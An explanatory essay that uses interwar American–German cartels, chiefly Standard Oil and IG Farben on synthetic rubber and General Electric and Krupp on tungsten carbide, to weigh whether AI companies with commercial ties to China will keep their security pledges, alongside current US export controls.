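# Commercial ties to rival states and the reliability of AI companies' security pledges

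## Foreign commercial ties and company pledges: the basic ideas

Companies often earn money in a rival state, meaning one that their home government treats as a strategic competitor or a likely adversary. If such a company also promises to protect its technology or turn away certain customers, keeping the promise can cost it some of that money, so it is uncertain whether the company will keep its word. The same question arose in the 1920s and 1930s, when many large American firms had patent agreements, market-sharing contracts or subsidiaries in Germany. Wartime investigators later opened their files. AI companies and their main chip supplier, Nvidia, now face similar choices over China. Several of them have made security pledges, which are public promises to protect their technology, deny it to certain users or hold back a dangerous model. One large difference is that the United States went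 to war with Germany in December 1941, after more than two years of neutrality, whereas the United States and China are at peace and may remain so.

### Six kinds of tie

Commercial entanglement is a firm's dependence on a foreign state or its companies. It can take at least six forms, which influence the firm's conduct in different ways.

A contract creates a binding duty. During the Second World War the chemical company DuPont made clear plastic sheet for the noses of bombers, under a licence that capped its output at half the capacity of another producer, Rohm & Haas of Philadelphia. The Post War World Council's *International Cartels and World Peace* (1944), a pamphlet condensing a study that the economist Corwin Edwards wrote for a Senate subcommittee, prints a letter in which a DuPont executive describes telling Mr Haas that the plant was full until October and asking whether DuPont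 should explain the limit to the government or whether Haas would lift it. Haas lifted it. The licence was part of a wider arrangement with two German firms, according to Martin's *Wall Street and the Nazi Cartels*, a chapter from the 1950 memoir of a Justice Department investigator. The clause could hold back bomber production even if nobody at DuPont wished Germany well.

Sales create no such duty. The firm can stop selling and lose the revenue, so the pressure affects its judgement and its political activity. The greater its market exposure (the share of revenue or growth that depends on customers in, or controlled from, a given country), the more it gains by lobbying its own government to keep that market open. The foreign government can also use its purchases as leverage. In a 1945 book, Albert Hirschman analysed how states shape trade patterns to their strategic advantage. Eichengreen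 recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that economists ignored the book at the time but have recently taken it up again.

Governments can use a company's foreign assets as leverage, because a factory cannot leave when relations worsen. Philips, the Dutch electrical firm, controlled about 80 companies, mostly in Europe and South America, through a holding company in Eindhoven. Expecting a German invasion, it moved its head office to Curaçao and put many of the companies under trusteeships with a British and an American bank. Its own executives kept the real power for as long as they were free to use it. Few owners had this option. Edwards observed that a subsidiary that refused to work with the government controlling its territory would only be forced to do so, and that its owners considered such a sacrifice "quixotic".

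Knowledge shared with a foreign partner can spread further than intended. Partners in the closest patent agreements exchanged operating experience as well as inventions, and Edwards found that details of technology, and sometimes of military production, went abroad while public officials knew nothing of the arrangement. Information also flowed the other way. Once America was at war, Martin's unit questioned engineers from American firms with German partners and learned that three factories at Schweinfurt made practically all of Germany's important precision bearings. Unlike the other ties, shared knowledge cannot be taken back by ending the relationship. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are an extreme case because anyone who copies them can run the model.

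Investors have influence through votes, board seats and the threat to withhold further money. DuPont and a subsidiary of IG Farben, the combine that dominated the German chemical industry, jointly owned the Bayer-Semesan Company. Both did all their American business in seed disinfectants through it, so neither could easily act against the other in that trade without harming a company it partly owned. A foreign fund with a 1% stake and no board seat has much less leverage.

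Personal relationships can also divide a manager's loyalty. In December 1945 Senator Harley Kilgore charged that American economic officials in occupied Germany, many of them from large industrial and financial firms, were "still sympathetic to their old cartel partners". *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) reports this charge alongside the account of John Stedman, secretary of the committee that reviewed the failed programme to break up German industry. Stedman blamed unenthusiastic American officials, but also confused aims and a lack of support from the Germans and the other occupying powers. Divided loyalty is probably the hardest of these influences to prove, because a manager would often act the same way out of friendship as out of commercial interest.

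A firm can also suspend a tie without giving it up. When war broke out in 1939, cartel partners in opposing countries often suspended their agreements on the understanding that they would renew them in full after the war. Some German firms let American partners supply their South American customers during the war, provided that the Americans withdrew when it ended. Such a firm has stopped trading with its partner but still has a reason to protect the partner's interests.

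### A test of self-interest

A simple way to predict whether a pledge will hold is to treat breaking it as a gamble. Let R be the revenue the firm forgoes by keeping the pledge, p the chance that someone catches it if it cheats, and L its loss if caught. Self-interest favours keeping the pledge when

R < p × L

Economists apply the same reasoning to regulation. In a review of work on enforcement, Heyes sets out the standard model, in which a profit-maximising firm complies only if compliance costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection. The model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it regards a certain loss of $100 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 as equally bad.

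In an invented example, a company has promised not to serve customers controlled from a rival state, and it forgoes $500 million in revenue by keeping the promise. If it cheated and outsiders found out, it would lose $2 billion in fines, government contracts and other customers. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $400 million, so the company gains by cheating. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is $1 billion, so it does better to keep its promise. The break-even chance is 25%. Strictly, the comparison should use profit instead of revenue. If only $200 million of the $500 million would remain after costs, even a 20% chance of exposure would be enough to favour keeping the promise.

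Firms seldom leave records that allow such a calculation. DuPont did, in a case unrelated to foreign rivals. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses litigation documents to reconstruct a 1984 meeting about PFOA, a toxic chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. The executives knew that PFOA accumulated in human blood and had reached local water supplies. They could stop using it, continue with an incinerator to cut emissions, or continue without one. They chose the third option and doubled production. The incinerator would have cost about $19 million over its life, in 1984 dollars. DuPont eventually paid legal penalties worth about $100 million when discounted to 1984. Leaving reputation aside, the incinerator made financial sense only if the executives put the chance of detection above 19%. Shapira and Zingales cannot show what chance the executives assumed, but find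 it hard to imagine that it was so high, because DuPont was held to account only after several unlikely events.

Much of the result comes from delay. The largest settlement, $670 million, came in 2017, and at the study's 9.8% interest rate it was worth only about $31 million in 1984. Similarly, if the invented company's $2 billion loss comes ten years late, it is worth $771 million today when discounted at 10% a year, and cheating is profitable even with a 50% chance of exposure. The managers who make the decision may also have left by the time the penalty comes. When news of PFOA came out, those responsible in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

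Reputation may not fill the gap. Shapira and Zingales conclude that it deters well when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and badly when harm is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. The damage from passing technology to a rival state looks more like the second sort, because it may take years to appear, falls on a whole country, and is hard to trace to one sale. Bigger penalties may not help either, because the company usually holds the evidence, and a larger L gives it more reason to hide that evidence, which lowers p.

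The test leaves out several factors. Some executives keep a promise at a loss because they believe in it, while others persuade themselves that they can break one. Edwards thought it easy for directors to persuade themselves that there was "no treason in the pursuit of an obvious business advantage". Staff can resign, protest or go to the press, which makes breaking a pledge more damaging and more likely to be exposed. The law matters most, because a pledge not to make a sale that a statute already forbids costs the firm no lawful income. A pledge costs money only where it goes further than the law.

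### Interwar cartels and the law

The law was unclear for American firms in the 1930s. Many of their German ties were cartels, which are agreements between competing firms to divide markets, limit output, fix prices or share patents. Cartels are illegal almost everywhere today, but they were an ordinary way to run an industry between the wars. Hewitt (2024), in *Monopoly Menace*, cites contemporary estimates that international business agreements grew from about 114 on the eve of the First World War to more than 1,000 on the eve of the Second, when they covered nearly half of world trade. Prices were falling, unemployment was high, and governments, industrialists and many socialists had lost faith in free competition as a cure. Some also hoped that agreements between industries would help keep the peace. *Legitimising Cartels* describes how the League of Nations and the International Chamber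 of Commerce defended cartels as useful and resisted public control of them.

European law generally tolerated this. Germany's 1923 cartel law, which historians usually count as Europe's first competition statute, regulated cartels without banning them. After the crash of 1929, several governments made many businesses join cartels.

American law was stricter. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade, including trade with foreign nations. *The Antitrust Laws in Foreign Commerce*, a Michigan Law Review article, explains that American companies still joined international cartels, often because they believed they could not otherwise trade abroad, and on the theory that restrictions attached to patent and know-how licences were lawful. The partners patented their inventions in every country that an agreement covered, then licensed them so that each partner had certain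 territories to itself. For twenty or more classes of product, DuPont took the United States and Central America, while Imperial Chemical Industries of Britain took the British Empire outside Canada. Because such contracts often covered future inventions, they could outlast any single patent. A patent holder may lawfully exclude competitors from its invention, but it was much more doubtful whether two holders could combine their rights to divide up the world.

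The government responded with a wave of prosecutions in the 1940s. By 1942 the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, under Thurman Arnold, had counted at least 162 agreements between IG Farben and major American and British companies. Because the prosecutions came later, an American firm that honoured a German contract in 1935 was not plainly defying its government, and it had usually made no public promise to break. That weakens the comparison with an AI company that publishes a pledge and then abandons it. But the period allows another comparison, because the same firms faced a remote legal threat in the early 1930s and a serious one ten years later.

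### Export controls and the Entity List

Today's firms work under more explicit rules. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system under a 2018 statute. The system includes a trade blacklist called the Entity List. The bureau's *Policy Guidance* defines it as a list of foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to whom specified items may be sent only under licence. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explain that the government's policy is to refuse all licences for controlled items to some listed parties and to apply narrower requirements to others. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, adds names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote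 to remove one, according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it. The list covers shipments to the named parties but not purchases from them.

These rules change often, and the cost of a pledge changes with them. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by certain listed ones. That November it suspended the extension for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. A firm that has promised to refuse such affiliates gives up lawful sales during the suspension and would give up far fewer if the rule returned. Another change tightened the rules. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies with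 headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Before that, a Chinese company could use chips located outside China over the internet.

### Who made the historical record

Much of the evidence about interwar firms comes from people with a case to make. Antitrust prosecutors took letters and contracts from company files. Senate committees investigating the causes of wartime shortages held hearings and published many of the same papers. The companies answered in testimony and in statements to their shareholders. Later historians have drawn on wider sources. Hewitt cites League of Nations reports, trade-union papers and the German federal archives, and Crane uses internal records of the American office that tried to break up German industry after the war.

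The slant is easiest to see in popular accounts. Reimann (1942), in *Patents for Hitler*, drew on the hearings and antitrust files to describe the cartels as Hitler's "secret weapon", and the general counsel of the Senate Patents Committee wrote the introduction. Yet Reimann also calls the Americans who signed the agreements simply businessmen seeking to strengthen their competitive position, and Edwards judged that American firms were generally unaware of or indifferent to the political significance of what they did. Both writers were hostile to cartels, which makes their agreement on this point somewhat more credible.

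Investigators could also read more into a document than it contained. Martin writes that Bendix, an American maker of aircraft equipment, stood by an agreement with Siemens of Germany in 1941 and forbade its British partner, Zenith, to license carburettor patents that the Air Ministry wanted. But in the letter he quotes, Zenith tells Bendix that it has already refused the ministry, because it does not want departures from the contract to complicate business after the war. The letter is good evidence that a contract can affect a firm's conduct in wartime, but much weaker evidence that Bendix gave the order.

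Scandals are over-represented because investigators went where they suspected wrongdoing. A company that turned down a German partner in 1929, or let an agreement lapse in 1935, gave them little reason to seize its letters. Some misconduct is missing too, because an investigation could end early with a consent decree, a court order that a defendant accepts to settle a case, usually without admitting guilt. Martin complains that one such decree ended the government's search of the files of the drug company Sterling Products. Since unknown numbers of both good and bad cases are missing, nobody can calculate from these records how often firms with foreign ties put those ties ahead of their own country's security. The letters and contracts are much better evidence of how a particular tie worked inside a particular firm. Shapira and Zingales similarly use DuPont's papers to explain how a respected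 company came to pollute for decades, and make no claim about how many others did.

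## Standard Oil, IG Farben and synthetic rubber

The tie between IG Farben and the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey is perhaps the best documented of the interwar ties. In March 1942 the Justice Department accused Standard, then the largest American oil company, of having held back synthetic rubber in the United States for the sake of its German partner. Japan was then overrunning the plantations that supplied most of America's natural rubber. Senators held hearings, Standard and the government fought over the patents until 1948, and Farben's directors gave their own account on trial at Nuremberg. The letters and contracts that came out show that the tie changed Standard's conduct, but they are much less clear on whether it caused the rubber shortage.

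### The bargains of 1929 and 1930

Farben was formed by a merger in 1925 and eventually controlled some 40,000 patent rights, according to the judgment in *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), by the US Military Tribunal Nuremberg. Its chemists could make gasoline from coal. Standard wanted the process because oil reserves looked limited, and because the same chemistry seemed likely to yield more gasoline from crude oil. Talks began in 1926. In 1929 the two companies set up the Standard-I.G. Company to license Farben's oil-related patents everywhere outside Germany. Standard held 80% and Farben 20%.

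Standard paid more than $35 million in stock and cash, according to the federal district court in *Standard Oil Co. v. Markham* (S.D.N.Y. 1945). *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee by an economist at City College of New York, counts 546,011 Standard shares and values them at $65 million. By either figure, Farben became a large shareholder in its American partner.

The companies also divided their fields, with Standard recognising Farben's priority in chemicals and Farben deferring to Standard in oil everywhere except Germany. Both had reasons to cooperate, as the Second Circuit explained in *Standard Oil Co. v. Clark* (1947), an appeal ruling in the later patent dispute. Farben's technology was far ahead of Standard's and could have seriously harmed Standard if a competitor had it, while Farben's one-fifth share of the royalties gave it an interest in passing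 on improvements. On November 9, 1929, Standard's president, Walter Teagle, wrote that if a law or a government ever stopped either side from performing its obligations, the companies would negotiate again "in the spirit of the present agreements" and adapt to the new conditions. Teagle did not mention war, but his letter committed both companies to look together for a way around legal obstacles.

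The partners created Jasco in 1930 to handle new chemicals made from oil or natural gas, which fell between their two fields. Each partner took five shares. They meant to develop processes for making these chemicals "jointly on the basis of equality (50-50)", although the company that invented a process would take five-eighths of the revenue.

Neither partner in Jasco had an automatic right to the other's inventions. An inventor had to offer a new process and negotiate in good faith, but the process passed to Jasco only after both sides had agreed on its definition, marketing, royalties and control, and on what to do about existing commitments. Both American courts later held that the contract alone gave Standard no property rights in Farben's rubber processes. Standard therefore needed Farben's consent to do anything with them, and Farben needed the German government's. Solo reports that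 as early as 1927 the Germans had asked for an exchange of letters that put company policy under "governmental authority". Access to each other's work was also unequal, because Farben shared in research and licensing in the United States, while Americans could see its German research only with specific permission.

### What each side disclosed about Buna and butyl

Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. German chemists made similar chains from butadiene, which they produced first from coal and limestone and later also from oil and gas. They combined butadiene with styrene to make Buna S, which could replace natural rubber in tyres, and with acrylonitrile to make Buna N, an oil-resistant rubber for special uses. In 1937 two Standard chemists, R. M. Thomas and W. J. Sparks, combined isobutylene, a refinery by-product, with a small amount of butadiene to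 make a different rubber, which Standard called butyl.

By then the German government was treating rubber as a military matter. It made synthetic rubber part of its drive for self-sufficiency, and it paid for and directed the work. Farben tried to conceal how far this limited its freedom. In March 1934 it told its New York subsidiary, Chemnyco, not to let foreign industry "gain the impression" that Farben could not negotiate freely. After meeting army ordnance officers in June 1935, Farben described the exchange with Standard in a memorandum as "untenable" for work done for the Air Ministry. In 1937 officials agreed that Farben could tell its partners about new aviation-fuel plants only shortly before production began, and only if it presented them as "large-scale experiments". Judge Paul Hebert collected these papers in a separate opinion in the IG Farben case at the US Military Tribunal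 in Nuremberg.

In March 1938, Fritz ter Meer, Farben's leading technical expert, attended a meeting at the Economics Ministry that covered rubber. A memorandum of the meeting describes American companies asking for Buna licences and Farben answering "in a dilatory way". American law did not force patent owners to grant licences, and Farben's main Buna patents would last until 1950 and 1951, but Farben feared that an open refusal might provoke Congress into passing a compulsory-licensing law. Its talks with Standard and the tyre makers Goodrich and Goodyear had so far served only to calm the Americans and discourage them from doing their own work on rubber.

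The following month ter Meer wrote to Frank Howard, who directed Standard's research and its international patent agreements, that he was seeking permission from the authorities and expected it to take several months. Howard answered on April 20 that Standard could not "safely delay" organising the American business beyond the autumn. To that extent he was pushing for American rubber, but in another letter of 1938 he wrote that Standard could do nothing without permission and that its only course was "loyally to preserve the restrictions they have put upon us". The source for this second letter is an April 1942 article in The New Republic, which was campaigning against Standard and quoted the letter without its context. The same article quotes company papers to show that Standard knew by 1935 that Farben was holding back for military reasons.

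Standard was more open with Farben than Farben was with Standard. Thurman Arnold, the antitrust chief, testified that Standard sent butyl information to Germany in 1938. Solo contrasts Standard's full disclosure of butyl with Farben's refusal in 1940 to describe its equipment for making Buna. When a US Navy representative came to inspect butyl, a Standard employee reported that he "could not very well steer his interest away from the process" but was certain that the visitor had left with only the most general idea of it. The employee may have been guarding a trade secret from everybody, but the Navy still learned less about this American invention than Farben did.

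Other evidence favours Standard. In January 1939 Howard visited the Army and Navy Munitions Board, the military's office for planning industrial supplies, to ask about its interest in rubber. His chief chemist returned on January 12 to describe Buna N, Buna S and butyl. Howard had also opposed a proposal from Hermann Schmitz, Farben's finance chief, to sell Buna to the British and Dutch interests that controlled natural rubber. Standard's executive committee noted in October 1938 that those buyers might well suppress the process.

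German policy loosened somewhat that month. The Economics Ministry allowed Farben to use Buna patents and know-how abroad, though Farben still needed consent to pass on fundamental new knowledge. German experts then visited the United States with tyres, test data and advice on mixing the rubber. In testimony reproduced by the Mazal Library, Carl Krauch, a Farben director who also held government posts, recalled that Howard asked him around the end of the year whether Berlin objected to the exchange of knowledge. Howard evidently understood that the German government had a say in what Farben could tell him.

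### Tetraethyl lead

The clearest military benefit to Germany came from tetraethyl lead, an additive that raises the octane rating of gasoline. The German air force needed it for aviation fuel. In 1938, on Hermann Göring's direct order, Farben borrowed 500 tons of it from the American Ethyl Export Corporation. A Farben witness at Nuremberg said that German plants made enough for ordinary purposes but not for a war, and that the air ministry wanted a stock to last until they could make enough. Standard and General Motors each owned half of the Ethyl business.

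Farben also learned how to manufacture the additive. In a June 1944 memorandum, its staff wrote that shortly before the war the Americans had "presented us with the production plans complete with experimental knowledge", which spared Germany years of dangerous development. They added that Farben had no contractual right to the process, that the Americans had never before licensed it abroad, and that Standard had helped at Farben's urgent request, with permission that the American War Department gave after long deliberation. The memorandum is in the record of the Nuremberg Military Tribunal. If it is accurate, Standard did more for Farben than the contract required, and the American government approved.

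There is reason to doubt parts of the 1944 memorandum. Late in 1943 Robert Haslam, a Standard vice-president, argued in a lecture that the United States could not have fought at its existing technical level without what Standard had received from Farben. Standard was under attack at home and needed to show that America had gained from the relationship. August von Knieriem, Farben's chief lawyer, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that he and a colleague then feared a charge of treason in Germany. They had the memorandum prepared as a defence, so its writers had a strong motive to play up what Germany had received and play down what it had given. Each company was assuring its own government that it had got the better of the other. The witness also gave separate evidence about the loan of 500 tons, so that claim does not rest on the memorandum alone.

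### The Hague, September 1939

War in Europe made the partnership awkward for Standard, which did business with Britain and France. It was also potentially dangerous for Farben, because the United States might seize its American property. Standard first bought Farben's 200 shares in the Standard-I.G. Company for $20,000, their original price. In the last week of September, Howard met Friedrich Ringer of Farben at The Hague, in the neutral Netherlands. Ringer brought signed patent transfers with the recipient's name left blank.

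Their written memorandum divided the Jasco processes by territory. Jasco, which Standard now apparently owned outright, would have the United States and the British and French empires, and Farben would have the rest of the world. The parties first assigned Iraq to Standard, then to Farben when they found that Iraq was not at war with Germany. Ringer's batch did not include the Buna patents, which Farben delivered in December 1939 and June 1940. Farben was less willing to share practical knowledge. Shortly before the meeting, Ringer had reported ter Meer's view that there should be "no exchange of experience with respect to buna". Standard therefore acquired the right to make the rubber but not full instructions for making it.

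In a report that The New Republic quotes, Howard wrote that the two sides had tried to arrange a way of working that would last "through the term of the war, whether or not the U.S. came in". This could mean either that they were fully separating or that they were temporarily hiding their ties. Solo, who relied heavily on Howard's 1947 memoir, wrote that the agreement dissolved the old relationship. Charles Wyzanski, the federal judge who heard Howard testify, concluded that it did not.

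Wyzanski found that the memorandum did not faithfully record what the men had agreed. In the real agreement, Standard's side would hold the Jasco patents and Farben's Jasco shares in name only, and would return them at the end of the war or whenever Farben asked. With no confession to rely on, he inferred this from the parties' conduct. Farben had handed over patents for nothing, though it had no duty to transfer them. Neither company had estimated what its new territories would earn. Howard had, unusually for him, sent his superiors incomplete reports and kept sketchy notes. According to Ringer's own report, Howard had also rejected annual settlements between the companies because outsiders would see through them too easily. The companies agreed instead that the territories could be redrawn if either side did badly.

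The payments were consistent with this. Standard paid about $146,000 of Farben's own money to free Farben's Jasco shares from a bank that held them as security. It paid another $4,000 to a Dr Duisberg in New York, a Farben founder's son who had bought a claim to the shares only days before. The Second Circuit called him "just another dummy". Farben also held 170 shares in a third joint company, formed in 1938 to make gasoline from coal. Those shares had cost $17,000, and Standard offered Farben $100 for them.

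Wyzanski upheld the $20,000 share purchase because a neutral company could lawfully buy a belligerent's assets, even to avoid the effects of a coming war, if both sides meant the sale to be final. He ruled against Standard on the other deals because the parties expected to undo them. Cartel partners often expected to renew suspended arrangements, but Standard and IG Farben had also structured this suspension as a sale, which might mislead the American government.

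The Second Circuit noted that Standard also hid its German connections from British interests when the war began. In August 1942 Patrick Gibson, a special assistant to the Attorney General, testified that the agreement had forced British companies to pay royalties indirectly to Germany since the outbreak of war, according to *Standard Oil Under Fire Again*, a news report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past.

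### The reckoning of 1942

On March 25, 1942, the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of seized enemy assets, served Standard with an order that transferred Farben's interests in the patents and shares to himself. A few hours later, a federal court in New Jersey entered a consent decree that settled an antitrust suit filed the same day. The decree declared almost all the arrangements with Farben unlawful and ordered Standard to end them. It also required the patent companies to license anyone who applied, royalty-free during the war and at a reasonable rate afterwards. The fines came to $50,000, one seven-hundredth of what Standard had paid Farben in 1929. The licensing requirement was potentially much more costly, because it ended Standard's hope of controlling a new industry through patents.

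Arnold then testified to Harry Truman's Senate committee on the national defence programme that "Standard Oil delayed the use of buna rubber in this country", and he gave Hitler's wishes as the reason. Two days later the War Department won a wartime deferral of antitrust cases that might disrupt military production.

Standard's president, William Farish, rejected the charge. The company's main defence, then and in Haslam's lecture, was that the 1929 deal had brought German technology to America years before the country needed it. This is partly right, since Farben led the field and Solo credits Standard with bringing valuable products and refinery processes into the American economy. But the defence does not address the complaint about 1938, when Standard had a claim to share in a useful process and let Farben decide when Americans could use it.

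In May 1942 the Truman Committee found that Standard's officials had harmed the rubber programme but were personally patriotic. This finding fits the letters better than Arnold's broader suggestion that they had served Hitler. Howard pressed ter Meer for speed, refused to let the natural-rubber producers buy Buna, and still enforced Farben's restrictions because the partnership was worth more to Standard than an early start in rubber. Solo thought men like him were wholly absorbed in business and technique, and cited Howard's remark that "technology has to carry on" in war as in peace.

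Two years later Standard sued to recover the seized property. It won back its shares in the Standard-I.G. Company, 255 of the 425 shares in the coal-gasoline venture, and its rights to license Farben's patents in the oil industry. The government kept Farben's half of Jasco and Farben's Buna patents. The government had argued that Standard deserved nothing because it had broken the antitrust laws, but the Second Circuit disagreed because Standard had already been penalized for that offence through the decree.

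Standard lost more through its false account of Jasco. The 1942 decree described Jasco as wholly Standard's and ordered Standard to transfer some of its own patents to it. The courts later decided that half of Jasco had belonged to Farben all along and so now belonged to the government, which meant Standard had given the government a half-interest in the patents it had transferred. Standard asked for them back. The appeals judges refused, because the statement about ownership had been "part of their scheme to deceive their government" and had broken a legal duty to report foreign-owned stock. Standard then turned to the Supreme Court, which left that ruling in place in *Standard Oil Co. v. Clark* (1948).

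### Did the cartel delay American rubber?

Germany made far more synthetic rubber than the United States from 1939 to 1942. It produced about 20,000 tons in 1939, 40,000 in 1940, 70,000 in 1941 and 100,000 in 1942. The United States produced about 2,000, 3,000, 8,000 and 22,000 tons in the same years, much of it special-purpose rubber unsuited to tyres. In 1941, the year it entered the war, the country used 775,000 tons of rubber of all kinds, and its synthetic plants covered about 1% of that. American synthetic output rose to about 230,000 tons in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944.

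Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged in their indictment, printed with the tribunal's trial record, that Farben's agreements with Standard had delayed Buna rubber in the United States until 1940. They also charged that Farben had promised to seek Berlin's permission to release the process but had never intended to release it.

The majority of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal was not persuaded that Farben had kept its latest results from the Americans. It accepted that Farben had told the German government it was doing so, in breach of its contract, but ter Meer testified that this message was false. He said Berlin had helped pay for Buna and disliked Farben's foreign contracts, so he had told officials what they wanted to hear to stop them interfering, while Farben went on sharing its results as agreed. Two Standard officials supported him with affidavits on the value of what they had received.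 The majority added that the record did not identify any information Farben had withheld.

Ter Meer had good reason to deceive Berlin before and during the war, and equally good reason to deceive the court in 1948, when he was on trial for helping to prepare a war of aggression. The Standard officials had their company's reputation to protect. His story is still plausible, because a firm with commitments to both a foreign partner and a dictatorship would probably tell each that it came first. He had written to Krauch in January 1942 that Farben had never made its methods for producing butadiene and Buna available abroad, apart from a licence to Italy. The 1938 memorandum about dilatory answers recorded what Farben was telling German officials, so it too could be part of the pretence.

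Hebert, the third judge, agreed with the acquittals on the aggressive-war charges but rejected this explanation. He thought Farben had sought permission only for show while helping the authorities withhold know-how. He found a record of "duplicity" that had undoubtedly helped, "to some degree", to delay the rearmament of Germany's enemies.

On rubber, the evidence from outside Berlin gives Hebert some support. Ter Meer's letters to Howard described difficult negotiations, and the visits with tyres and test data came after the ministry relaxed its policy. Ringer's note about withholding experience was internal and went to Farben's lawyer, not to a government official. In 1940 Farben told Standard itself that it would not describe the Buna equipment, so the refusal could not have been meant only to impress Berlin. However, defence counsel told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Farben had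 developed an oil-based Buna process especially for America from about 1937, offered it to Standard in late 1938 and demonstrated it to Standard's engineers at its Oppau plant. Farben probably released patents, tyre data and perhaps a demonstration, but kept back much of the practical knowledge needed to run a factory. This would explain how ter Meer could assure Berlin that he had not honoured the contract and later claim that he had.

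Even if Farben had disclosed everything, American companies might not have built a factory. Natural rubber cost less than synthetic, and the majority of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal gave this as a reason not to assume that Farben's secrecy explained why America lagged behind. Germany had built its industry with state money because it lacked the foreign currency to import rubber and feared a blockade. American tyre makers had neither problem in 1938, and Standard's salesmen had to argue that Buna treads were tougher and so worth a higher price. Some companies were still interested. Ter Meer told the ministry that Buna S might soon cost about as much in America as the average price of natural rubber, and that Goodyear and the chemical company Dow were experimenting carefully. Farben's restrictions may have deprived such firms of several years of practice, but not of several years of large-scale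 production, because nobody had yet offered to pay for that.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the cartel. Farben owned the patents and, even without an American partner, could have refused to license them to any American company. Standard's involvement gave the United States a way to get Buna, but it also made the delay easier to sustain, because a respected American company was telling the tyre makers to wait.

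Standard's own conduct after 1939 is in some ways stronger evidence against it. After it acquired the patents, it served Goodyear and Goodrich with formal notices of infringement during the emergency of 1941. It also held rights to a method of making butadiene from coal, closely related to making it from alcohol, but an oil company had no reason to develop a competitor to its own raw material. In May 1942, under public pressure, Farish offered the Secretary of Agriculture a royalty-free process for making butadiene from grain alcohol and admitted that Standard had no commercial experience with it. Solo inferred that nobody in America, including Standard, had properly tested a method that might have mattered to national survival. He argued that a company can block a line of development by owning patents that do not interest it, because other inventors expect to be sued. He did not claim that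 Standard had buried the method deliberately.

The government, meanwhile, was slow. In January 1939 Howard found that it had no plan for losing its supply of natural rubber. That autumn Standard proposed a jointly owned rubber company, in which it would hold 51% and the tyre makers most of the rest. The Munitions Board gave Standard a letter of encouragement but no money. Standard circulated the full plan in January 1940 and dropped it three months later, ostensibly because it feared an antitrust suit, so antitrust law also contributed to the delay. In Solo's view, the plan was the only prospect that ever arose for a privately developed synthetic rubber industry.

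After Germany conquered western Europe, a federal defence committee asked the interested companies how much synthetic rubber capacity they would like to build and added up the answers. By July 1940 it had settled on plants for 100,000 tons a year. Standard's representative had earlier objected to a 25,000-ton proposal as worse than nothing, arguing that it would fill the market for special-purpose rubber and discourage the companies developing the general-purpose kind. The plan then went to Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending. In November, with the president's support, Jones asked the oil and tyre executives what they could do for about $30 million, later reduced that to $25 million, and cut the programme to 40,000 tons.

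By this point the restrictions from Germany no longer explain much. Standard held the American patents and the companies were offering to build, but Jones, a government official, chose the smaller programme. His choice looked less reckless at the time than it does now, because the processes were unproven on a large American scale and the sea route to Asia was still open. Even if the larger plan's full 100,000 tons had been in production in 1941, it would have met only about 13% of that year's demand, compared with 5% for the smaller one.

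## Tungsten carbide, magnesium and military optics

Prosecutors brought similar cases over tungsten carbide (used in cutting tools), magnesium (used in aircraft) and the optical instruments that aim guns. In each case an American firm had agreed with a German one to limit what it made, charged or sold. Such an agreement could leave the United States with too little productive capacity, or make the American firm turn away friendly customers such as Britain and France. It could also give Germany information about American arms production, often through the reports that the German partner used to check its royalties.

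The evidence is uneven because only the tungsten carbide case produced findings after a full trial. The magnesium and optics companies accepted consent decrees, so most of the evidence about them comes from letters that prosecutors picked out of the companies' files. Berge (1946), who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, printed many of the optics letters in *Cartels*, where he was arguing for the prosecutions.

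All these contracts were in force when Germany openly rearmed. In March 1935 the German government announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Versailles Treaty forbade. Some American executives had heard rumours earlier. Berge quotes a DuPont official who urged the Ethyl company in December 1934 not to give Germany its know-how, because of claims that Germany was "secretly arming".

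### General Electric and Krupp

Cemented tungsten carbide consists of very hard grains in a binder of cobalt or a similar metal. Toolmakers braze small tips of it onto steel shanks. Fortune magazine, which Reimann quotes, estimated that it made many machining jobs at least five times as fast. The German lamp maker Osram owned the original patents. It gave General Electric the American rights for making lamps and sold the remaining rights to Krupp, the arms manufacturer. In 1925 a General Electric engineer visiting Europe saw that the material had wider uses and brought home a sample less than an inch long. By 1928 the company was making substantial amounts for its own factories.

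General Electric and Krupp signed a tungsten carbide contract on November 5, 1928. Its terms appear in *United States v. General Electric Co* (1948), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. For at least 15 years, Krupp would assign General Electric its present and future American patents on the material. General Electric would set the American price for itself, its licensees and Krupp. A royalty of $5 on each pound sold went into a fund, and Krupp received two-thirds of what remained after legal costs. In April 1928, Krupp's American lawyers had explained that neither company could dominate the business alone, but that "by pooling the patents competition could be discouraged".

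The first price under the contract was $453 a pound, one and a half times the price of gold. The president of Carboloy, the General Electric subsidiary that ran the business, testified that production then cost between 6 and 12 cents a gram, or about $27 to $54 a pound. Berge writes that the American price had been under $50 before the contract and that the German price never rose above $50. The trial evidence partly supports him, because Krupp quoted an American dealer about 10 cents a gram, or $45 a pound, in August 1928. But users would have paid more than the dealer, and Chief Judge Knox, who tried the case, thought the evidence had not clearly established the earlier selling price. According to Reimann, the price stayed near $453 until 1936, when Carboloy cut it to $200 and gave special rebates to Ford and General Motors.

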